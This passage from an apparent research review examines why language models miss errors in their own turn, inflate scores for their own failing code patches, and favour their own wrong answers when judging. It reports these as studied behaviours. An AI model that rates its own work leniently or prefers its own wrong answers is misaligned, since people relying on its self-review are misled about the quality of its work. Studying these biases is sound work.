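Tsui attributes the blind spot to the example conversations models are trained on. People write and prefer polished answers, so these conversations rarely show an assistant making a mistake and then correcting it. Tsui looked at how often correction words such as "wait" occur. Text generated by models trained with reinforcement learning contains many of them, while the usual fine-tuning data has few examples of an error followed by its correction. This is a correlation, and the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

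The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that include errors and corrections, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0 percent. More than 98 percent of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model can hardly have learned the mathematics it needed from them. The accuracies behind that figure, in percent, are less tidy:

| Set | User's error, before → after | Own-turn error, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
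|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7 → 67.8 | 13.6 → 61.9 | 83 → 9 |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2 → 55.6 | 1.9 → 36.3 | 97 → 35 |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1 → 29.5 | 2.0 → 23.2 | 89 → 21 |

On the two easier sets, the trained model became about ten points worse at correcting the user's errors, which would shrink the measured blind spot even if self-correction had not improved. If its accuracy on user errors in GSM8K-SC had stayed at 65.2 percent, the remaining blind spot would have been 44 percent instead of 35. Most of the change still comes from the model correcting many more errors in its own turn, so the result holds, but the 76 percent figure slightly overstates it.

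It is also unclear whether such training would help with errors the model makes itself, since Tsui measured the effect on planted ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, give reason for doubt. They trained three small models on multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. In a fifth of the training chains, they replaced correct steps with wrong ones, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the right step. They then cut chains off just after an error and checked whether the model flagged it.

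The trained models were good at flagging planted errors but much worse at flagging natural ones, which Wu and colleagues took from a sister model trained only on correct chains. On Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 model flagged 94 percent of the planted errors but only 8 percent of the natural ones. For a Gemma 3 model on multiplication, the figures were 83 and 20 percent. Even when a model flagged a natural error, it often repeated the wrong step.

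For multiplication, the planted errors were of the right kind. Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 planted errors at the point where the sister model had gone wrong, and these included at least 95 percent of the natural errors, digit for digit. But the models had not trained on the mistakes a model tends to make at that point in that particular problem. A model's own error, unlike most planted ones, is the step to which it assigned the highest probability.

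Tsui's traces came from models that had reasoned at length, so models may learn something from them that they would not learn from Wu and colleagues' artificial traces. But we can't tell from the 76 percent figure, because the test errors were planted.

### Models trained to reason

Tsui found that reasoning-trained models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they corrected more errors in their own turn than in the user's message. A version of Llama-3.3-70B that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 reasoning traces corrected 88.9 percent of the GSM8K-SC errors in the user's message and 91.6 percent of those in its own turn. Many of these models start with a correction word without being prompted to. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model in the Qwen family, began 73 percent of its GSM8K-SC continuations with "Wait".

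Adding that word makes an ordinary model nearly as accurate as a reasoning model. Averaged over the three sets, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 56.7 to 90.2 percent, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning-trained counterpart, reached 90.8. The word raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 4.5 to 79.3 percent, compared with 89.4 in reasoning mode. On planted errors, then, much of what reasoning training adds seems to be a habit of rechecking.

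These models may still not catch most of their own mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) covers failures that arose in the models' own reasoning. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning-trained models recovered from a detected failure two to three times as often as ordinary ones, though still only 23.0 percent of the time on a set of visual puzzles. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often.

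### A direction for whose turn it is

Tsui also looked for the effect inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer of a model turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui found a direction in these activations that tracks whether a text belongs to the user's turn or the model's. While the model processed an error in its own turn, Tsui shifted its activations along this direction towards the user's side, without changing the text.

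The shift changed how often the model corrected the error, which would not be expected if the direction were only a by-product of formatting. On GSM8K-SC, a moderate shift raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9 to 25.8 percent. An equally large shift in a random direction left it at 1.9 percent, and a shift the opposite way lowered it to 0. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0 to 31.4 percent. The direction came from GSM8K-SC but also worked on PRM800K-SC for both models, and on SCLI5 for Llama.

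This is good evidence that the role label has a causal effect, at least in two small models. The effect explains only part of the blind spot, since Llama corrected 65.2 percent of the same errors when they were actually in the user's message. Stronger shifts raised accuracy further on GSM8K-SC but did damage elsewhere. At that strength, Llama sometimes began a new turn, as if replying to its own text. This suggests that the direction encodes both who wrote the text and whose turn it is to write, so steering doesn't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of being due to reply.

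"Wait" appears to work through a different mechanism. Tsui found that the word barely moved either model's activations along the same direction, although both models corrected far more errors after it.

### The errors models really made

All the large effects so far come from planted errors. Tsui found much smaller effects when testing the models on their own errors. Those errors came from three small models' answers to questions from two existing benchmarks, ProcessBench and RewardBench 2.

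| Model | Source of the errors | Errors | Right answer when shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | ProcessBench (mathematics) | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ProcessBench (mathematics) | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ProcessBench (mathematics) | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench 2 (facts) | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2 (facts) | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2 (mathematics) | 138 | 4.3% |

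The blind-spot formula is useless here because Tsui chose errors that the model had failed to correct. Accuracy in the model's own turn is therefore zero by construction, and the blind spot is 100 percent whether the model corrects 5 percent or 90 percent of the errors when they appear in the user's message. Accuracy in the user's message is more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 65.2 percent with planted errors in school problems and 9.9 percent with the model's own errors in ProcessBench. ProcessBench is harder, but that does not fully explain the gap, because accuracy is still only 12.4 percent without its two sets of olympiad-level problems.

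The models had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these errors, since a model that failed in its single attempt might have succeeded if asked directly to check or given more room to reason. The label's effect could be smaller than that, because solving a problem afresh sometimes gives the right answer anyway, and Tsui's test has no condition in which the model tries again with the error still in its own turn.

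The 64.5 percent is the share of corrections that disappear when the same errors are shown as the model's own instead of the user's. It isn't a failure rate in use either, because outsiders chose the errors, and the models could easily correct most of them when the user seemed to have made them. At least at this size, models don't correct most of their real errors under either label.

### One wrong claim under five conditions

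A model in Tsui's test can stop. Chen and colleagues address this problem by giving the model a new turn in every condition, with the same request to audit its reasoning and name any intermediate result that looks wrong.

They start from a model's correct reasoning and insert a wrong claim among its private working notes, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They keep only tasks on which the model goes on for two more turns without correcting the claim. Then they compare five conditions:

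1. The model gets only the request to audit.
2. A user message repeats the wrong claim before the request.
3. A user message repeats it with "Wait" in front.
4. A message repeats it as the output of a calculator.
5. A system message repeats it as an entry in the model's memory.

In conditions two to five, the repeated claim matches the original character for character, and a program checks this on every trial. Chen and colleagues used 30 tasks in each of 12 combinations of model and subject. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model explicitly rejected the claim. It covers nine of the combinations and omits the "Wait" condition.

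| Model and task | Request only | User message | Tool output | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0 | 80 | 57 | 63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 67 | 73 | 67 | 90 |
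| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53 | 50 | 53 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, arithmetic | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

At least one outside label produced a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations, with gains of 23 to 93 points. Nine remain significant under a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. These gains probably overstate the typical effect somewhat, because Chen and colleagues report them on tasks chosen because the model failed to correct itself on them, and the range excludes labels that had no effect.

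Adding "Wait" before the repeated claim had no further effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the role matters, not the word. Their test doesn't contradict Tsui's, in which "Wait" appeared in the model's own turn and the model had to continue from it.

### Naming the error without getting more answers right

Relabelling made the models name the error far more often, but it didn't reliably improve their final answers. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B often recompute the right value without naming the error, as the trials without relabelling showed. In Chen and colleagues' eight comparisons on these two models, final accuracy changed by between −13 and +17 points, and none of the changes was significant.

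A label that leads to more rejections of the claim can also lead to fewer correct answers. When the claim appeared as a memory entry, Llama rejected it in 87 percent of trials but gave the right final answer in only 57 percent. When the claim appeared as tool output, Llama rejected it in 3 percent of trials and answered correctly in 87 percent. With 30 tasks, differences of this size could be partly due to chance, but they mean that the gains in the table can't be read as gains in accuracy.

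### Does the label help, or the pointing?

Another problem with the comparison is that only the baseline condition requires the model to find the wrong claim among its other notes. In the other four conditions, the experimenters repeat just that claim immediately before the request. This reveals the location of the error, and finding it is the hard part according to Tyen and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the claim in the same late position but inside the model's own notes. On Qwen2.5-72B, explicit correction rose only from 17 to 23 percent, compared with 70 percent for the memory entry. They interpret this as isolating the effect of the role. The result shows that repetition alone isn't enough. But a note that repeats an earlier note reads like a confirmation of it, so it may not draw attention to the claim as a separate message does.

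Other variants also suggest that the chat role does not fully explain the gain. Putting the claim in plain brackets, with no role label, brought the rate to 33 percent, and wrapping it in a neutral tag brought it to 40 percent, so marking the claim as a separate object accounts for a good part of the gain. When Chen and colleagues kept the system role but replaced the word "memory" with nonsense letters, the rate was 30 percent, no better than with brackets. Replacing it with "retrieved" gave 63 percent, and "note" gave 50 percent. The system role therefore seems to have little effect without a word that identifies the kind of text.

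Warnings that leave the claim where it is did much worse. Telling the model that its previous thoughts may contain errors lowered the rate from 17 to 3 percent. Chen and colleagues interpret all this as a lack of "addressability", meaning that the model can check the claim but doesn't treat part of its own notes as something it can name and reject. They attribute this to training that rewards responding to other people's messages far more than acting on one's own notes, an explanation close to Tsui's. The mechanism remains a conjecture, since they tried and failed to predict individual corrections from the model's final-layer activations.

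### Does it matter which outsider wrote it?

Whether a text is presented as the model's own seems to matter more than which outside source it is attributed to. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes a bias towards keeping an earlier answer when that answer is visible. The bias almost disappeared when the experimenters told the model that the answer came from another language model of similar size. They said this in an ordinary sentence rather than using a role in the chat format.

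By contrast, *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that models' judgments of logical fallacies stayed stable when only the stated source changed. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes a similar test, in which models received a wrong draft on questions they could answer correctly alone. The draft was attributed to a teammate, to an unverified tool or to nobody. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly in 27, 25 and 28 percent of cases respectively, compared with 2 percent with no draft. The stated source also made little difference for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6.

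Those results are also a reason not to assume that an outside label always makes a model more critical, since a checker may just follow someone else's reasoning. In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic and ordering tasks, models adopted an outside claim in at most 3.3 percent of trials by default, whereas Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from its own notes in 83 percent. But adding an instruction to treat the memory entry as true raised Qwen's rate for outside claims to 70 percent.

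### What an outside checker gets for free

When a second model is given a solution to check, the solution nearly always appears as a message from someone else. Tsui notes that systems of several models may partly avoid the blind spot for this reason alone. A trial that compares self-correction in the same conversation with review by another model therefore counts any benefit of this presentation as an advantage of the second model, although the solver could have been shown its own solution the same way.

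On the swapped-object puzzles, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 9.6 percent with the error in its own turn and 99.6 percent with the same error in the user's message, so moving the text produces nearly all of the possible gain. A second model that scored 99 percent would look about 90 points better than self-correction, but Qwen3-14B does just as well once the text is moved. With Llama-3.1-8B's own errors in ProcessBench, moving the text rescued 9.9 percent. If another model corrected, say, 40 percent of those errors, about 30 points would still have to be explained by that model's knowledge or ability.

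## Reviewing one's own work in the same conversation or in a fresh one

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether presentation also matters for a model's real work by asking models to judge their own code. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of issues reported in open-source software. A model received an issue and the relevant files, and wrote a patch, a code change meant to resolve the issue. The software's own tests then showed whether the patch worked. Khullar and colleagues picked issues that a weaker model had failed to resolve, so that wrong patches would be plausible.

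The model then gave each patch a correctness score of up to 10, in one of three settings:

- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and scores it in a single response.
- **Following turn:** the patch stands in the conversation as the model's earlier output, and the user asks for a score.
- **Fresh context:** a user message in a new conversation presents the patch as a proposal and doesn't name its author.

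They measured how well the scores separated working patches from failing ones using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When GPT-5 scored its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the following turn and 0.89 in the same turn.

The same model rates the same patches in all three settings, so a lack of ability or knowledge cannot explain the drop. GPT-5 could tell nearly all of its failing patches from its working ones, but did worse when the conversation presented them as its own. Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias.

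### Wrong patches gain the most

Khullar and colleagues found that when models scored patches they had written, they mainly raised the scores of failing patches, bringing them closer to those of working ones. No choice of pass mark can undo that. Adding two points to every patch would be less harmful, because the user could raise the pass mark by two and the AUROC wouldn't change. Part of the asymmetry may come from the scale, since working patches probably started nearer the top and had less room to rise.

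Telling a model that it wrote some code has little effect on how it rates that code. Khullar and colleagues tested this on risk scores for insecure code, not on judgments of correctness. In a fresh context, a model's average score typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the code to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The scores moved much more when the code appeared in the conversation as something the model had just produced.

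That seems to conflict with *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, where one sentence attributing the earlier answer to another model almost removed the bias towards keeping it. Without that sentence, models that received advice changed their earlier answer in 17.2 percent of cases when that answer was visible and in 33.2 percent when it was hidden. Perhaps a sentence can remove a model's impression that it wrote an answer but can't create that impression when nothing else in the conversation suggests it. The tasks also differ, so this is only a guess.

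### When Claude scores GPT-5's code

Khullar and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 score GPT-5's patches in the two settings that make a patch look like the rater's own work. Claude's AUROC was 0.99 in both. (The paper says elsewhere that it leaves out same-turn results on other models' work, so the following-turn figure is the safer one.)

This result rules out the idea that the two settings produce bad scores no matter who wrote the code. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of authorship, because the rater changed as well. Claude might be less lenient than GPT-5 towards any patch in that position, including its own. A grid in which models scored each other's patches addresses this problem better. The inflation was largest when the same model wrote and rated the patch, and was often small or absent otherwise.

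GPT-5 also reached 0.99 when given the patches in a fresh context, so the comparison also doesn't show that Claude is better than GPT-5 at finding errors in GPT-5's code. On these tasks, starting a new conversation helped as much as using a model from another family.

A developer could easily miss the problem by testing same-conversation review on a fixed set of patches written by another model. The AUROC might be near 0.99, and the developer would set the pass mark accordingly. In use, the model would review its own patches, and its scores would be less reliable than the test suggested.

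Khullar and colleagues found little leniency toward other models' patches, while Tsui found a large blind spot with errors the tested models hadn't made. These results are compatible because the models in Tsui's test could end their turn without checking anything. Khullar and colleagues always asked for a score, so they measured leniency in a check that does take place.

### Cross-Context Review

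Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared same-conversation and fresh-context review on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each then received five planted errors, one of each type:

- a factual error, such as crediting a protocol to OpenAI that Anthropic created
- an internal contradiction
- something that would not work in the intended setting
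- a passage that readers could misunderstand
- an important omission

The model had planted these errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained none of the reasoning that normally leads to a mistake. If that reasoning makes a model defend its errors, this design would understate the benefit of reviewing the work in a fresh conversation.

Claude reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. The table gives the averages. F1 combines the two columns before it into one score that is low if either of them is low.

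| What the reviewer sees | Planted errors found | Findings that match a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The request and the work, in a fresh session | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The whole conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than a single review in the original conversation, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had claimed a clear advantage for the fresh session, but that came from the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2 percent and the original conversation 25.7. In the second run, the original conversation was ahead, 28.6 to 25.0. Song excluded the third run because 92 percent of the descriptions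 of findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. With that run included, the fresh session's advantage would have been significant.

Only the comparison with the second review held up across runs (p = 0.004). Song included the second review to check whether a fresh session helps merely because it is another look at the work. A second look in the same conversation evidently didn't help in the same way. However, the experiment script included an instruction for the second review to concentrate on parts the model hadn't pointed out before. A model that follows this instruction will tend to leave out the errors it has already reported, which were probably the easiest to find. The second review's low score may therefore be due as much to the instruction as to staying in the same conversation.

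Song also did not include a condition that gave the original conversation more computation without asking for a second review. The closest comparison is a calculation in Song's later paper that pools the findings of two reviews. In the first run, two fresh reviews together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while the first and second reviews in the original conversation together found 53. This matches the number of reviews and avoids the problem with the instruction, because errors found in either review count. But the fresh sessions did best in the first run. Depending on which runs are paired, two fresh reviews found between 30.0 and 42.7 percent of the errors, a range that includes the original conversation's 35.3 percent.

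Language complicates the comparison further. Claude reviewed in Korean in the original conversation but usually in English in fresh sessions. Using English might have improved the reviews, if the model reasons better in English, but it might also have lowered their scores, because the program that matched findings to planted errors compared their wording with Korean descriptions. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a follow-up to the study, used a program that handled Korean word endings better, which raised the fresh session's F1 from 28.6 to 37.6 percent even though the reviews themselves had not improved. Since the matching rule alone can change a score by nine points, a difference of 1.5 points between conditions means little.

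Khullar and colleagues found a large benefit from a fresh context, while Song found no certain benefit. One likely reason is that Claude had not made the planted errors itself. The requests also differed. Song asked for a list of specific problems under five headings, which forces a reviewer to look for faults, whereas a single score leaves more room for a favourable overall impression.

### Does longer reasoning remove the leniency?

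Tsui found almost no blind spot in models trained to reason at length, but Khullar and colleagues report that reasoning doesn't reduce self-attribution bias. They varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before giving a score, and found no consistent improvement. This test covered only one model and, like the test of stated authorship, used scores for risky code. But GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, and its AUROC on correctness fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

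Tsui compared models with and without reasoning training, whereas Khullar and colleagues varied the reasoning budget of a single model that could already reason at length. The typical example contains 30 correction words in one large collection of training text by reasoning models and 170 in another, compared with none in ordinary fine-tuning data. If training instils a habit of rechecking, both results can be true, because a model that already has the habit may gain little from a larger budget.

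The difference between the tasks may also matter. A model that continues a faulty solution still has to reach an answer, and a wrong number gets in the way of the next step. But a model scoring a finished patch can find the code plausible and give it an 8 without running into a contradiction. This can't be the whole explanation, because a reasoning model can work through the patch before scoring it.

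The source of the errors explains more of the difference between these findings. Self-attribution bias was strongest when a model judged its own output and often vanished when it judged another model's. Nearly all of Tsui's tests used errors that the model hadn't made, so they would tend to miss this leniency even if reasoning models showed a lot of it. Reasoning training may well fix models' failure to start checking while leaving them too lenient towards their own conclusions.

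Khullar and colleagues report that the bias remains in the following turn, even though the model no longer sees the hidden reasoning it did while writing the patch. Rereading that reasoning therefore can't be the only cause. In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning, which they think may be because the conversation then looks less like the one in which the model wrote the code.

An experimenter could settle the matter by collecting a reasoning model's own wrong solutions to mathematics problems, adding planted errors of similar difficulty, and asking the model either to continue each solution or to score it, but none of these studies did so.

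### Errors that survive a fresh context

Reviewing its work in a fresh context can help a model catch errors that it is able to recognize but would otherwise overlook. This caught nearly all the errors that same-turn scores had missed in GPT-5's patches, but no measurable number in Song's documents and at most about a tenth in Tsui's test of small models on their own errors.

The AUROC of 0.99 is also far from typical of fresh-context review. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines on average. A separate agent built on the same model then received the task and the patch and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It could read the whole code base but not run it.

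| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

These reviewers did little better than chance, although nothing in the conversation presented the patch as their own. They probably learned little from the patch either, because agents that saw only the task, before any attempt, were slightly better at predicting which attempts would succeed, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. The differences are within the margin of error, but a reviewer who can judge a patch should do clearly better than one who hasn't seen it.

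In a test with 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches. On GPT's patches, both models had an AUROC of 0.55. On Gemini's, Gemini reached 0.57 and GPT only 0.39. With so few tasks, these figures are very rough, but they give no sign that either model caught what the other had missed in its own patches. The likely reason is that the patches were too hard for either model to judge.

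Telling the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped somewhat. When Kaddour and colleagues did this, the share of failing patches that received an estimate of 70 percent or more fell from 72 to 45 percent. GPT's estimates fell about equally for working and failing patches, so they were no better at distinguishing the two. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failing patches than for working ones, though the differences could be due to chance.

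Review in a fresh conversation can also reject too many correct solutions. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 100 olympiad problems, and it got 52 right. A second call to the same model, which saw only the problem and the solution, rejected 85 percent of the wrong solutions but also 35 percent of the right ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reviewed the same solutions and rejected 56 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the right ones.

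Which reviewer is better depends on how the answers will be used. By Tanveer's counts, Gemini accepted 41 of its own solutions, and 34 of those (83 percent) were correct. The other reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, accepted 72, and 51 of those (71 percent) were correct. Self-review is better here for someone who wants only reliable answers, and gpt-oss-20b is better for someone who wants to avoid discarding correct ones. To stay within a usage limit, Tanveer showed reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, and the missing steps may have led Gemini to reject more solutions. In addition, 16 percent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, so its reported false acceptance rate is probably too high.

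A review in a fresh conversation will still miss errors that the model would accept in any conversation. In Song's later paper, of the errors that at least one of two fresh reviews by Claude found, both found 52.2 percent on average. The overlap between a fresh review and one in the original conversation was 59.9 percent, so leaving the conversation doesn't seem to have changed which errors Claude noticed. The overlap with reviews by other developers' models was lower, at 46.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 36.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a difference in how many errors each model finds can also lower it.

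Song's own manuscript contained errors that nobody had planted. A fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables, but missed that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names. Another fresh session found those while concentrating on the references. The first published version still credited Tsui with figures that don't appear in Tsui's paper. Even in a fresh session, a reviewer can reliably catch errors of this kind only by looking up the sources.

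## Whether models prefer their own answers when those are wrong

When a model checks its own solution in a fresh context, nothing marks the solution as its own, but the wording and habits of reasoning are still the model's. If models favour such text, they will be lenient towards their own errors in any conversation. Researchers test this by giving a model, called the judge, a question and two answers, one of which it wrote. The prompt labels the answers A and B without identifying who wrote them. The judge picks the better answer or, in some versions, can declare a tie. Both answers are presented the same way in the user's message, so leniency caused by the conversation's structure can't explain the result.

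A model's choice between two answers can depend heavily on their order. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that three commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, changed their verdicts on more than 45 percent of pairs when the answers swapped places. Experimenters therefore usually ask the model twice, once in each order, and combine the results.

### Recognition and familiarity

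The first explanation for self-preference was that models recognise their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied summaries of news articles in 2024. They found a linear correlation between models' ability to tell their own text from other text and the strength of their self-preference, according to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since some other feature of the text could lead to both.

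In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed that models prefer their own answers because the text is familiar to them. They used conversations in which people had voted for the better of two models' replies. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 as judge agreed in 94.5 percent of 1,960 cases. When people preferred the other model's reply, it agreed in 42.5 percent of 278 cases. They measured GPT-4's bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52. Three of the eight judges they tested had slightly negative scores.

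To test whether familiarity explains the bias, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each reply's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a given model. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity because the model chose words to which it assigned high probability. Most of the judges favoured replies with low perplexity, several of them more strongly than people did. For four of the six models in this part of the study, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the replies. If familiarity explains the bias, a judge doesn't need to recognise its own text, and it should also favour another model's text that reads like its own. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, so they didn't test the explanation on it.

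*Beyond the Surface* adds an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same humorous or attractive style, which should make the judge's own answer less familiar. Llama-3.1-8B's measured self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4 to 5.9. Wording therefore seems to account for part of the preference, and the content of the answers may account for the rest.

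### Why summaries and chat are poor tests

A model that prefers its own summaries may simply write better ones. Summaries have no answer key, so a high rate of self-preference could reflect either bias or good judgment. *Beyond the Surface* includes a case in which Qwen2.5-72B's apparent mild bias disappears once other models judge the answers. Qwen preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3 percent of comparisons, whereas Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0 percent. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5 percent of cases, so if anything, Qwen underrated its own answers.

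The study's DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a judge chooses its own answer minus the share in which the panel chooses the judge's answer. Qwen's score in this example is −2.2 points. The score's accuracy depends on the panel's, and the panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled pairs.

GPT-4's bias score of 0.52 may partly reflect how hard some cases were to judge. People preferred GPT-4's reply about seven times as often as the other reply, so the cases in which they preferred the other one were probably closer or more disputed. A neutral judge might also have agreed with people less often in those cases, but the score doesn't include a comparison with such a judge.

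### Right and wrong choices of oneself

Chen, Wei and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by using questions with known answers. They tested 11 judges of 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Every judge compared its answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. With different opponents for different judges, a judge facing weaker ones would have had more reason to choose itself. The questions came from three sets:

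- MATH500 has 500 competition problems in mathematics.
- MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, of which the study used 1,000.
- MBPP+ has short programming tasks, with tests that show whether the code works.

Only questions on which exactly one of the two answers is correct can show whether a choice was justified. Self-preference is legitimate if the judge's own answer is the correct one, and harmful if the judge chooses its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. The study measures them as

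legitimate share = correct choices of oneself / all choices of oneself

harmful rate = wrong choices of oneself / cases in which one is wrong and the other model is right.

The legitimate share and the harmful rate can both be high because they have different denominators. For example, a hypothetical judge might be right on 95 of 100 such questions, and choose its own answer on 92 of those 95 and on 4 of the 5 where it is wrong. Its legitimate share is 92 out of 96, or 96 percent, and its harmful rate is 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. The judge is usually justified when it chooses its own answer, but it misses most of its own errors.

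The table shows the results for some of the judges on MATH500, in percent, averaged over the seven opponents.

| Judge | Chooses itself, all questions | Picks the correct answer when only one is correct | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 66.9 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.3 | 82.2 | 34.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 26.5 | 71.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5 | 82.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.3 | 90.6 | 71.0 |
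| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2 | 92.4 | 86.2 |

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three sets. But Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge in the table, had the highest harmful rate. It chose its own answer in 86 percent of the comparisons where it was wrong and the other model was right, compared with 55 percent of all comparisons. Harmful rates also tended to rise with ability on MMLU, but only weakly on MBPP+.

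Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer nearly as often when only the other answer was right as when only its own was right. It did so 86 percent of the time in the first case, and must have done so more than 92 percent of the time in the second, or it couldn't have picked the correct answer 92.4 percent of the time overall. The rise from 55 to 86 percent doesn't mean that being wrong makes the model favor its own answer more, because the 55 percent includes questions on which both answers are right or both are wrong, where a tie is often the sensible verdict.

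Qwen2.5-72B's average harmful rate of 86 percent is also less reliable than it looks. The rate was 53 percent against GPT-4o, 50 percent against Mistral Small and 100 percent against each of the other five opponents. A strong model seldom fails a problem that a much weaker one solves, so the rates of 100 percent probably come from very few cases, but the average gives every opponent equal weight. The published formula also doesn't count a tie as a model choosing itself, yet ties seem to be handled differently in the tables. For example, Qwen2.5-3B chose itself over GPT-4o on only 6 of the 500 problems, far too few to produce the reported harmful rate of 36.3 percent for that pair.

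### Reasoning before the verdict

In the main experiment, judges had to give an immediate one-word or one-letter verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues also let five of them reason first, then tested five reasoning-trained models that DeepSeek had built from models of the same families and similar sizes. The harmful rates (%) on MATH500 and MBPP+ were as follows.

| Model family and size | MATH500: no reasoning | Short reasoning | Reasoning-trained model | MBPP+: no reasoning | Short reasoning | Reasoning-trained model |
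|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 29.5 | 22.8 | 15.3 | 65.4 | 21.1 | 12.9 |
| Llama 70B | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 44.1 | 34.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.9 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 47.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 59.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 53.6 | 41.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 50.2 | 30.1 | 5.4 |

Rates fell on MMLU too, but by less. Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 73.4 percent without reasoning to 68.5 percent with it, and its reasoning-trained counterpart's rate was 61.9 percent. The smaller drop would make sense if reasoning mainly lets a judge redo a calculation, because longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

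The effect of short reasoning is easier to interpret than the effect of reasoning training, because the judge and its answers stay the same. The reasoning-trained models judged answers they had written themselves, so both the judge and the errors changed. Qwen2.5-72B wasn't included in this test, so we don't know how much reasoning would have lowered its 86 percent.

### A judge that cannot tell

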